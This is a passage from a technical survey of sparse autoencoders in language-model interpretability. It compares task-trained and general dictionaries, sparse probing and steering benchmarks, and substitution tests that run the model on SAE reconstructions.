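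As a reference, they built a supervised dictionary from these three properties. To get the direction for "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged a head's activations over all prompts where this was true and subtracted the overall average, ā. An activation a for the sample sentence is then

a ≈ ā + u(indirect object = Mary) + u(subject = John) + u(indirect object comes first)

so three directions are enough. They computed the directions from 20,000 prompts and checked them on 5,000 others. Simple averages work here because the three properties vary independently, and in other cases they recommend a least-squares fit. The choice of properties matters too. Describing each sentence by its first, second and third name seems just as natural, but it approximates the model's behaviour poorly.

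Makelov and colleagues then put both this dictionary and the SAEs through the same tests. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations of a group of heads with reconstructions and measured the logit difference, the model's preference for the right name over the repeated one. It averages 3.3 in the intact model. For necessity, they did the reverse, and removed the reconstruction while keeping the error. They also kept the average reconstruction, so that the model still had general information such as grammar. If the reconstruction held everything relevant to the task, removing it should do as much damage as replacing the whole activation with its average:

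necessity score = 1 − |LD(average) − LD(removed)| / |LD(average) − LD(intact)|

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose that it falls to 0.3 with the average activation and to 0.9 with the reconstruction removed. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8. The missing 0.2 would mean that the error still contained something useful, such as the weakened copy of a feature that shrinkage leaves behind.

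The control test checks whether removing and adding only a few latents can change one property, such as a name from Mary to Anna. For each prompt, a greedy algorithm picks the latents that bring the activation closest to its value on the sentence with Anna. The algorithm ignores what the latents seem to mean, so a dictionary can pass even if it divides up the information in an unfamiliar way. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it would if the whole activation were replaced with the one from the sentence with Anna. The researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, since replacing nearly all of it would make success trivial.

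The supervised dictionary did well on all these tests. Swapping one direction for another gave the right prediction more than 80% of the time, except on the subject's name, where the test is not very informative because the prediction is often right without a swap.

The SAEs came in two kinds, both with the older ReLU encoder and L1 penalty:

| | Task-trained SAEs | Full-distribution SAEs |
|---|---|---|
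| Training data | 20,000 task prompts | 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages |
| Latents per dictionary | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Typical L0 | Below 25, on task prompts | 2 to 12, on web text |
| Typical recovery, compared with average ablation | Over 0.8 of the logit difference | 0.4 to 0.9 of the loss |

The task-trained SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised dictionary on sufficiency and necessity, and the full-distribution SAEs did worse still. The gap was larger on control. Changing two to six latents in the task-trained SAEs could edit the position of the indirect object and, to a small extent, its name. The full-distribution SAEs often required changing 32 or more, and some edits failed even then. Their edits also discarded far more of the reconstruction, sometimes nearly all of it.

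As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with frozen, random decoder directions. These gave much less control than the ordinary task-trained SAEs. Matching that control therefore takes learned directions as well as a sparse code fitted to the task. The baseline did about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, so for editing this task, directions learned on the full distribution were no more useful than random ones with an encoder fitted to the task.

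The comparison favours the task-trained SAEs because the researchers used task results to choose the sparsity penalty and stopping point for these SAEs, but not for the full-distribution ones. Between 20% and 90% of the latents in the full-distribution SAEs were also dead, which better training might have prevented. The study used one small model and one task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current SAEs. The direction of the gap fits the frequency argument, because sentences of this form are a tiny part of web text.

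Among the full-distribution SAEs, those with fewer active latents generally did better on the task tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on OpenWebText. Makelov and colleagues mention this only in passing, and didn't vary sparsity on its own to find out why. One likely reason is that when few latents are active, each accounts for more of the activation, so editing a few of them changes it more. Choosing an SAE by its loss on general text could therefore yield a worse one for a particular task.

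Both kinds of SAE had many interpretable latents, which looked similar, but neither reliably gave each name its own latent. Their latents mostly seemed to represent small, overlapping groups of names. This helps explain why edits required changing more latents than with the supervised dictionary. If "Mary" is the sum of two latents that each also help represent another name, changing Mary to Anna means removing two latents and adding two more.

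### Occlusion and over-splitting

When an autoencoder is trained only on the task, features of unrelated text don't compete for its capacity, but Makelov and colleagues found two failures that remained. Both occurred in the queries of one name mover head. These queries contain the names of both the indirect object and the subject, and ablating either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

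The SAEs usually had a latent for almost every indirect object but never for more than 22 of the 216 possible subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. The number of subject latents stayed low even when they tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, about 16 times the size of the supervised dictionary, and 100,000 training examples, more than all the possible combinations of names and positions. So neither a shortage of latents nor of data can be the cause.

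The researchers suspected that the length of the directions was the cause, because those for indirect objects were slightly longer on average. To test this, they subtracted a growing share of the indirect object's direction from every activation and trained new SAEs. The number of latents for subjects rose steadily and the number for indirect objects fell. Squared error amplifies small differences in length. Missing a direction of length 1.2 adds 1.44 to the error, compared with 1 for a direction of length 1. The effect also appeared in a toy model with random directions of the same lengths, although there it vanished when the researchers accepted looser matches between latents and names. In the frequency example, a latent's value was its frequency times the error it removes, and narrowing the text changes only the frequency.

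Over-splitting is the opposite problem. Whether the indirect object comes first is a yes-or-no property, but the SAEs divided it among ten or more latents. These latents had no clear meaning, and each was active on a small set of sentences that overlapped little with the others' sets. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because SAEs with different random starting weights or different training sentences split the property in ways that were more alike than chance would produce.

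A second toy model suggests that the training objective itself rewards splitting. Its activations form two clouds in 100 dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 2. Knowing which cloud an activation belongs to would explain only 4/104 of the variance, or less than 4%, because the distance between the centres contributes 4 while the variance within each cloud, which is 1 in every dimension, adds up to 100. Makelov and colleagues showed that an SAE with 1,000 suitably scaled random latents reaches a lower loss than the best two-latent SAE, for any L1 penalty and any amount of data. Splitting therefore gives a better sparse description of these activations, and is a mistake only if one wants latents to match properties that people would name, such as the cloud an activation belongs to.

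### Dictionaries for medicine, physics and robots

A domain is broader than a task, and usually nobody can list its relevant properties in advance to build a supervised dictionary. In 2024, Muhamed and colleagues showed how to specialise an existing SAE with little domain text. They started with a general SAE for Gemma 2B with 16,384 latents. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a search query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from OpenWebText, then continued training the SAE on the retrieved text for 1,000 steps. For comparison, they continued training another copy of the SAE on all of OpenWebText.

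The model predicted physics text better when its activations were replaced with reconstructions from the specialised SAEs than with those from the comparison SAE at the same L0. The specialised SAEs also covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers, where a token counts as covered if it is among the ten that some latent promotes most. The test included physics questions and answers, a format absent from the seed, which revealed overfitting. Repeated passes over the seed improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the questions. Retrieval by keywords also transferred worse to the questions than retrieval by similarity of meaning.

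Frequent properties still dominate within a domain, so Muhamed and colleagues also tried changing the average in the loss. For N tokens with losses L₁, …, L_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·Lᵢ))

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as t goes to zero and the largest single loss as t grows. With two tokens whose losses are 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the tilted loss at t = 2 is 2.66, so the badly reconstructed token counts for more. They report that SAEs trained with this loss detect more rare concepts at similar prediction quality, but give less precise control. In another test, they used specialised SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier of professions and report a 12.5% gain in accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. They chose which latents to remove using labels that a user would often lack, so this gain is closer to an upper limit than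 to an expected result.

O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with the original Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and the model's loss with their reconstructions was closer to its original loss. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations, while Gemma Scope latents active on the same text included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". The latents shown from both sets scored high on how well a description predicted their activity, so these scores do not measure how relevant a latent is to medicine.

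The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper describes no held-out medical text. All the questions had a uniform format, and Muhamed and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs can learn a format. The largest medical dictionary has about a million latents, or only 47 training tokens per latent. Overfitting is less of a concern for the smallest dictionary, which has about 3,000 tokens per latent.

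O'Neill and colleagues also examined what the SAEs missed. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the reconstruction error, reasoning that any error it can predict comes from directions the dictionary should have learned. The map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's, and they conclude that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn all the features a domain requires. But although the medical SAEs had a smaller total error, the part that no linear map can predict was a larger share of the activation's variance than with Gemma Scope, which doesn't suggest a complete dictionary. They also claim that the medical SAEs are better for steering, but give no results for it.

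These scores measure reconstruction, behaviour on medical text and the readability of descriptions. A specialist may judge the descriptions differently than a language model does. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses SAEs to interpret medical search, and clinicians working with the healthcare company Doctolib reviewed its interpretations.

For some models, a specialised dictionary is the natural choice from the start. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) studied seven policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Some also predict how the scene will change. The researchers trained a separate TopK SAE for each policy and each type of activation, such as those for current images, imagined future images and actions. They labelled a sample of latents by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into three groups. Memorised latents are specific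 to particular episodes or objects, reactive ones describe the present situation, and predictive ones carry information about later states or actions.

Predictive latents were clearest in the policy that generates predicted future images before choosing its actions. The memorised group is relevant to overfitting, but a latent that is active in a single episode may mean that the policy memorised the episode, or only that the SAE did. Mai and colleagues define the groups by when latents are active and what they predict, and these criteria do not distinguish the two cases. Testing the latents on new episodes would help.

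### Training on text from the model itself

The choice of training text affects faithfulness as well as coverage. If an SAE is trained on text unfamiliar to the model, its latents may describe patterns in that text more than what the model normally represents. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) therefore trained TopK SAEs on the model's activations for text generated by the model itself. They prompted the model with only the beginning-of-sequence token and usually sampled about 100 million tokens. They compared the resulting SAEs with SAEs trained on outside data.

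To measure stability, they trained each SAE twice from different random weights and paired the two sets of latents one to one to maximize the total similarity between paired directions. The shared feature ratio is the proportion of pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also measured the fake feature ratio, which is the proportion of latents active on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. Their other measures were explained variance, the change in the model's cross-entropy when reconstructions replaced its activations, and how well simple classifiers worked on the codes.

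SAEs trained on a model's own generated text did better than SAEs trained on instruction data, which is unfamiliar to a base model. On Pythia 2.8B, the shared feature ratio was 0.29 with self-generated text and 0.13 to 0.22 with three instruction datasets. On Pythia 1.4B, it was 0.71 with self-generated text and within 0.002 of that with two of the three instruction datasets. Training the 2.8B model's SAE on text generated by the 1.4B model lowered its ratio to 0.23, although both models had the same training data.

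The SAEs trained on self-generated text were less stable than those trained on either of two collections of ordinary web text in four of five models, and fell between the two in the fifth, GPT-2. However, they had a lower fake feature ratio in five of seven models and did better in the classification tests. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models know, and that larger generated datasets might close the gap in stability. Sampling from the model also doesn't solve the frequency problem, because the model rarely produces rare things. A property that comes up once in a billion tokens will probably be absent from a sample of 100 million.

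Neither ratio measures faithfulness directly. Two SAEs can learn the same directions even if the model doesn't use them, and a latent that is active on random tokens may match a real feature, such as one for nonsense text. The model's own text is also not always the right text to train on. Studying refusal, for example, requires text that includes requests the model would refuse. O'Neill and colleagues cite 2024 work by Connor Kissane and others in which SAEs trained on pretraining text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data did.

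### Selecting latents from a general dictionary

The alternative is to keep a general dictionary and use only the latents relevant to the task. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) does this to detect inputs outside a permitted domain. The method runs a pretrained SAE at each of several consecutive layers and averages each latent's value over the input's tokens. It removes latents that are active on almost everything, then lists the k strongest remaining latents at each layer, without their values. The way these lists change from layer to layer indicates whether the input is in the domain. Other researchers select latents by their effect on the output and connect them into circuits.

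Selection takes little compute and little domain text. The latents also keep their meaning across domains, so one can check whether a "medical" latent is also active on legal text. Selection suits models with good open dictionaries, and questions where nobody knows in advance what will matter. But it can't supply latents that the general dictionary lacks, such as those for the missing London boroughs. Relevant latents also aren't necessarily good for editing. The full-distribution SAEs of Makelov and colleagues had many interpretable latents for names and positions but still gave poor control.

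Training a new dictionary makes more sense when the important properties are rare in general text, when domain text is plentiful, or when no open dictionary exists, as with most robot policies. Continuing to train a general SAE on retrieved text is a reasonable compromise, and Muhamed and colleagues' physics experiments took under 12 hours on four graphics cards. The test data should then include domain text in a format absent from the SAE's training data, because testing only on the familiar format would have missed the overfitting they found.

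## Practical tasks: autoencoder latents against simpler methods

Researchers have no list of the model's true features to check SAEs against, so some judge SAEs by whether they help with practical tasks, such as flagging harmful requests. If latents match the model's own features, a concept that the model represents should correspond to one or a few latents. A classifier that uses only those latents should detect the concept at least as well as one that uses the whole activation. It might do better, because with fewer inputs it is less likely to fit chance patterns in its training examples. Changing the same latents should control the concept without disturbing much else.

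Success on a practical task would be only indirect evidence that an autoencoder's latents match the model's computation. A latent can track a concept closely even if no later layer uses it, and a direction can push the output towards a topic through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. Some tests are also too easy. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely changed from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

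Poor performance on a practical task can also have several causes. The dictionary may lack the concept or split it across many latents. The model may have no single feature for the concept, so even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to represent it. Or sparse codes may offer only a small advantage even when they contain the right features.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. Sparse probing gives the classifier only a few latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, do it as follows:

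1. Run the model on labelled prompts and record the activation at one layer for each prompt's last token.
2. Encode each activation with the SAE.
3. For each latent, compare its average value on prompts with the property and on prompts without it. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the k values into a probability.
5. Score it on new prompts, and compare it with a logistic regression fitted to the raw activation.

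The score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random prompt with the property higher than a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. Most of their results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs, with k set to 16 or 128. They compared the SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

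Trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test score would produce some wins by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose a method for each task by its score on validation data, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved test scores. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

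That result isn't very surprising, because a good classifier needs little help when data are plentiful. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful in four harder regimes:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance: from 5% to 95% of the examples have the property.
- Label noise: up to half of the training examples have their labels flipped at random.
- Covariate shift: the test prompts differ in kind from the training prompts, for instance in language.

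For the first two regimes, the researchers repeated the test with the imagined user. Validation data are unreliable when labels are noisy or prompts are shifted, so in those regimes they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any regime, and they often did worse than logistic regression under covariate shift.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, which a language model described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. It was strongly active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The description was accurate for the text it was based on, but the latent responded to something narrower than the concept of a living room.

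Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each latent's highest value in the prompt slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest values in this way on about 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But Anthropic's baseline took the highest value of each coordinate of the activation, and single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. A better baseline uses one learned vector to weight the tokens and another to score them, like a small attention head. SAE probes beat this baseline on 8.7% of the datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

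A wide set of tasks could still miss an important concept at which SAEs excel. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one candidate, harmful intent in a user's request. Their training data mixed harmful and harmless requests, and they added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply) to some of the harmful ones. They also embedded harmful text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a classifier couldn't rely on alarming vocabulary. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

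A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Compared with probes on the original activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test examples and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions use all the latents, so choosing too few can't explain the loss, and the SAE must have discarded some of the information that generalises. It remains unclear whether a better SAE would keep this information in a few latents, or whether harmful intent is a mixture of many features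 that a linear probe can add up.

The team announced that it would give basic SAE research a lower priority. It considered its own result too weak to justify the change on its own, but also cited similar failures by others at probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

### Detecting and steering with labelled latents

These probing experiments use labelled examples to choose latents. A ready-made dictionary would be more convenient if one could look up a concept in a list of latent descriptions and use the matching latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested this on 500 concepts taken from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the detection test included texts that use a related word in a different sense.

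For steering, Wu and colleagues added a latent's direction to Gemma's activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Steering the model so strongly that it repeats one word therefore scores zero.

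The simplest rival is the difference in means. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. These are the averages over two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers in each:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
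| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAE's poor detection score comes from the descriptions of its latents. Using 144 labelled texts to choose the latent, rather than the descriptions, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often focus on single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because a latent with a wrong description is tested on the wrong concept, while the other methods learn from correct examples. But counting words did about as well as the better-chosen latent, so an AUC of 0.917 isn't strong evidence that the latent matches one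 of the model's features.

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detect a concept didn't help with steering either. Later layers don't necessarily respond to a direction that can be used to detect a concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore select latents by their effect on the output. They multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that produces the model's logits to list the tokens it should promote. They then amplify the latent while running the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record the rank r and probability p of the listed token that ranks highest in the model's output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is the amount by which amplification increases (1 − r/V)p. A latent for forms of the word "hair" scored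 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced coherent sentences about hair. A latent that responded to the word "primary" scored almost zero, and amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school".

Arad and colleagues found that few latents both respond to particular tokens and promote them. Latents in early layers mostly respond to input tokens, and latents that promote tokens are more common in late layers. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave AxBench steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting scored above 1.07 at both layers.

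The improvement is real but smaller than it looks. SAEs scored 0.191 and 0.140 at these layers in Wu and colleagues' tests, but 0.293 and 0.387 in Arad and colleagues' set-up before any filtering, so other changes account for part of the gain. Removing a latent also seems to remove its concept from the average, while the rival methods' averages cover all the concepts. In another of Arad and colleagues' tests, a cutoff of just 0.01 excluded about 60% of the latents. The remaining latents have a demonstrable causal effect, but the filter doesn't test whether the model uses them in the same way on its own.

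Better descriptions of latents also helped. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange sites. They counted a latent as predicting a tag when it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, and kept the pairs whose predictions best matched the users' tags. On several sites, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though not to prompting. Adding Arad and colleagues' output score to the selection helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage". The steered answers included the requested concept almost as well as prompted answers did, so most of the remaining gap to prompting comes from fluency and following instructions.

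The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Popular tags are easier concepts, and prompting also scored higher on them.

Selecting one latent may still be wrong if an SAE has split a feature among several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most statistically associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so they may be worth adding to the selection. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues found that editing a single name could require changing many latents.

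### What reconstruction scores miss

Researchers who design SAEs usually compare them by reconstruction at a given L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested whether this predicts usefulness. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The benchmark has eight measures:

| Measure | What a good SAE does |
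|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Its reconstructions avoid most of the damage that removing the activation does to the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | A language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | One latent, or a few, can detect a given concept |
| Absorption | A general latent stays active when a more specific one also applies |
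| RAVEL | Editing latents can move Paris to Japan without changing the language that people speak there |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents lowers accuracy on questions about hazardous biology but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal | Ablating a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablating the latents for one class harms that class's classifier but not the others |

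Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, but they were the best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0, including sparse probing, absorption and spurious correlation removal. As the dictionary grew, most other designs scored worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal, even though their reconstructions and automated descriptions improved. Matryoshka SAEs with larger dictionaries scored only slightly worse on absorption than those with smaller ones, and were generally better at removing spurious correlations.

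Absorption can make the usual scores misleading. When a dog latent fires in place of the animal latent, the SAE can reconstruct the activation just as well with one fewer active latent, so it gets a better score. But anyone who uses the animal latent to detect animals will miss the dogs.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared when L0 exceeded 200, and on Pythia-160M they were no better at removing spurious correlations. The best SAEs for probing with a single latent had the old ReLU design and an unusually high L0. Probing results are also noisy. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on their own tasks and found a slight improvement in the newer ones that wasn't statistically significant. SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, and on several of its tasks simpler methods beat every SAE, so it can help someone choose an SAE, but a high rank doesn't show that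 using one is worthwhile.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position* that most of the negative results come from the wrong kind of task. Probing, steering and unlearning all begin with a concept that somebody has already named, so one can collect examples and fit a classifier, or just ask the model to include the concept. An SAE is at a disadvantage in detection because its code can't contain more information than the activation it encodes. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions.

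Discovery tasks are different because the goal is to find a concept that the researcher couldn't have named in advance. For example, a researcher might ask why people click on some headlines more than others. A linear probe trained on clicks can predict them, but it produces one direction that may combine many reasons. An SAE provides thousands of latents as separate candidates. The researcher can find the latents that best predict clicks, then ask a language model to describe the texts that activate them. The concept this reveals may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

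The argument explains why SAEs do worse than simpler methods on known concepts, but it gives weaker support for the claim that they do better at discovering unknown ones. Two of the negative studies include small examples of discovery, with mixed results. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated their harmful requests from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that went on to beat the SAE. They doubted that they would have spotted the problem with linear probes alone.

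Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But their baseline, a logistic regression, also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over millions of tokens of other text. Another latent, for ungrammatical text, led them to wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority answer from three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, though the single latent was more accurate on them. In both cases they found the problem with the SAE first and then checked whether the baseline could have found it, which is easier than finding it with the baseline from the start.

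Work from 2026 makes the contrast between known and unknown concepts less sharp. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results suggest that SAEs handle known concepts less badly than AxBench implied, and Peng and colleagues accept that results there are improving. For unknown concepts, SAEs may have stronger alternatives than *Position* assumes. *Position* argues for SAEs partly on the grounds that a model's own neurons are too polysemantic to provide a readable list of candidates. If Cammarata's preliminary audit holds up, many MLP neurons could provide such a list without any extra training. Arora and colleagues' small neuron circuits also support this possibility.

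Mai and colleagues' study of robot policies is closer to the use Peng and colleagues recommend, because nobody had a list of what those policies represent. It also shows the need for a separate check, because Mai and colleagues could not tell from their criteria whether the policy had memorised something or only the SAE had.

Checking a concept proposed for headlines is fairly simple. Researchers can label new headlines for the concept without using the SAE and test whether it still predicts clicks. If it does, the finding is useful even when the language model that supplied the activations never uses the latent. Smith and colleagues point out that one can even debug a dataset with an SAE trained on a different model from the one that will use the data. Such successes are evidence about the data, but they provide little evidence about whether latents match the model's features.

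Testing whether latents help researchers discover something about the model itself requires a stricter comparison. Researchers could train an unusual behaviour into a model and ask separate teams to find it, some using SAE latents and others using neurons, probes or a simple search of the training data. Autoencoders that describe activations in text would need the same comparison when used for audits.

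## Substitution tests: running the model on the reconstruction

A practical task tests a code only indirectly. A more direct test is to make the model itself use the code. In a substitution test, researchers replace activations with their reconstructions partway through the model and measure how much the output changes. The usual version has four steps:

1. Run the model normally on a text and record its loss, L_original.
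2. Run it again up to the chosen layer, then encode and decode every token's activation with the SAE.
3. Put the reconstructions in place of the activations, let the remaining layers run, and record the loss, L_SAE.
4. Run the model once more with the activations ablated, and record L_ablated.

The score is then

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

A score of 1 means that the reconstructions leave the loss unchanged, and 0 means that they do as much damage as ablation.

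### The baseline matters as much as the reconstruction

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on some text, 3.0 with the reconstructions and 13.0 with the activations set to zero. Loss recovered is high, at (13.0 − 3.0)/(13.0 − 2.0), or 0.91, even though the reconstructions raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 7.4 to 20. On average, the model's uncertainty rises from that of a choice among about 7 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among about 20.

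The score is high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 if it gave every token the same probability, so a loss of 13.0 is worse than guessing uniformly. Replacing each activation with the average activation usually raises the loss less, because the average keeps what all activations have in common. If the loss with that baseline is 7.0, the same reconstructions score only (7.0 − 3.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 0.80.

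Scores from different places in the model aren't comparable either. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers have computed, whereas zeroing one layer's attention output removes a single update. If zeroing the attention output raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.1, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.05 scores just 0.5, although it raises the loss far less than the one that scored 0.91. The plain increase in loss, L_SAE − L_original, avoids both problems.

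Even the plain increase in loss depends only on the probabilities given to the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "water" 0.1, and with the reconstruction it gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word is "tea", the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Top-token agreement, the share of positions where both runs rank the same token first, is also unaffected by this change. It can also fall because of near ties. If two tokens go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes although the KL divergence is below 0.001. KL divergence is the most informative of these measures, but a given value is hard to interpret in practice.

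Gao and colleagues therefore converted the damage into training compute. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as training compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute would produce a model with a given loss. With their SAE of 16 million latents in place, GPT-4's loss was that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. This measure is demanding. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, about the slope that early scaling studies found, the rise from 2.0 to 3.0 in the example corresponds to dividing the compute by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The conversion needs a scaling curve for the model, which outsiders rarely have. The 10% figure also describes average loss, so it doesn't mean that the SAE captures a tenth of what GPT-4 can do.

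### Results by layer and site

He and colleagues trained all their Qwen3 dictionaries in the same way, which makes the dictionaries useful for comparing parts of a model. They report changes in loss on held-out educational web pages. In Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs generally preserved performance better than reconstructions of attention outputs did. For the residual stream and MLP outputs, the damage was small in the first two layers, rose markedly in layers 2 to 4 and gradually declined after that.

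Attention outputs did worst, which is surprising because an attention output is only one update among many, so replacing it should disturb the model less than replacing the whole residual stream. He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens, which would make errors in them more harmful, but they did not test this.

Their results also show that a more accurate reconstruction does not always preserve a real model's behaviour better. In Qwen3-4B, the SAEs for attention outputs had high explained variance, while those for MLP outputs had notably lower values in the middle layers. The MLP reconstructions nevertheless did less damage to the model's predictions. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the loss.

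*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) tested whether late reconstructions do less damage only because fewer layers remain to amplify the error. It compared the original and substituted runs of Llama-3-8B at various distances after the substitution. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers. Those introduced at layers 24 to 30 started smaller and hardly grew, so the late layers had better reconstructions as well as weaker amplification. On GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

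### What the reconstruction leaves out

The distance between an activation and its reconstruction can understate the damage to the model's output, because an SAE's errors can do more harm than random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. For each activation, he chose a random point at the same distance as the SAE's reconstruction and ran the model on each. The reconstructions produced a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors accumulating over a text didn't explain it either, because the gap remained when he replaced the activation of a single token. For attention SAEs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

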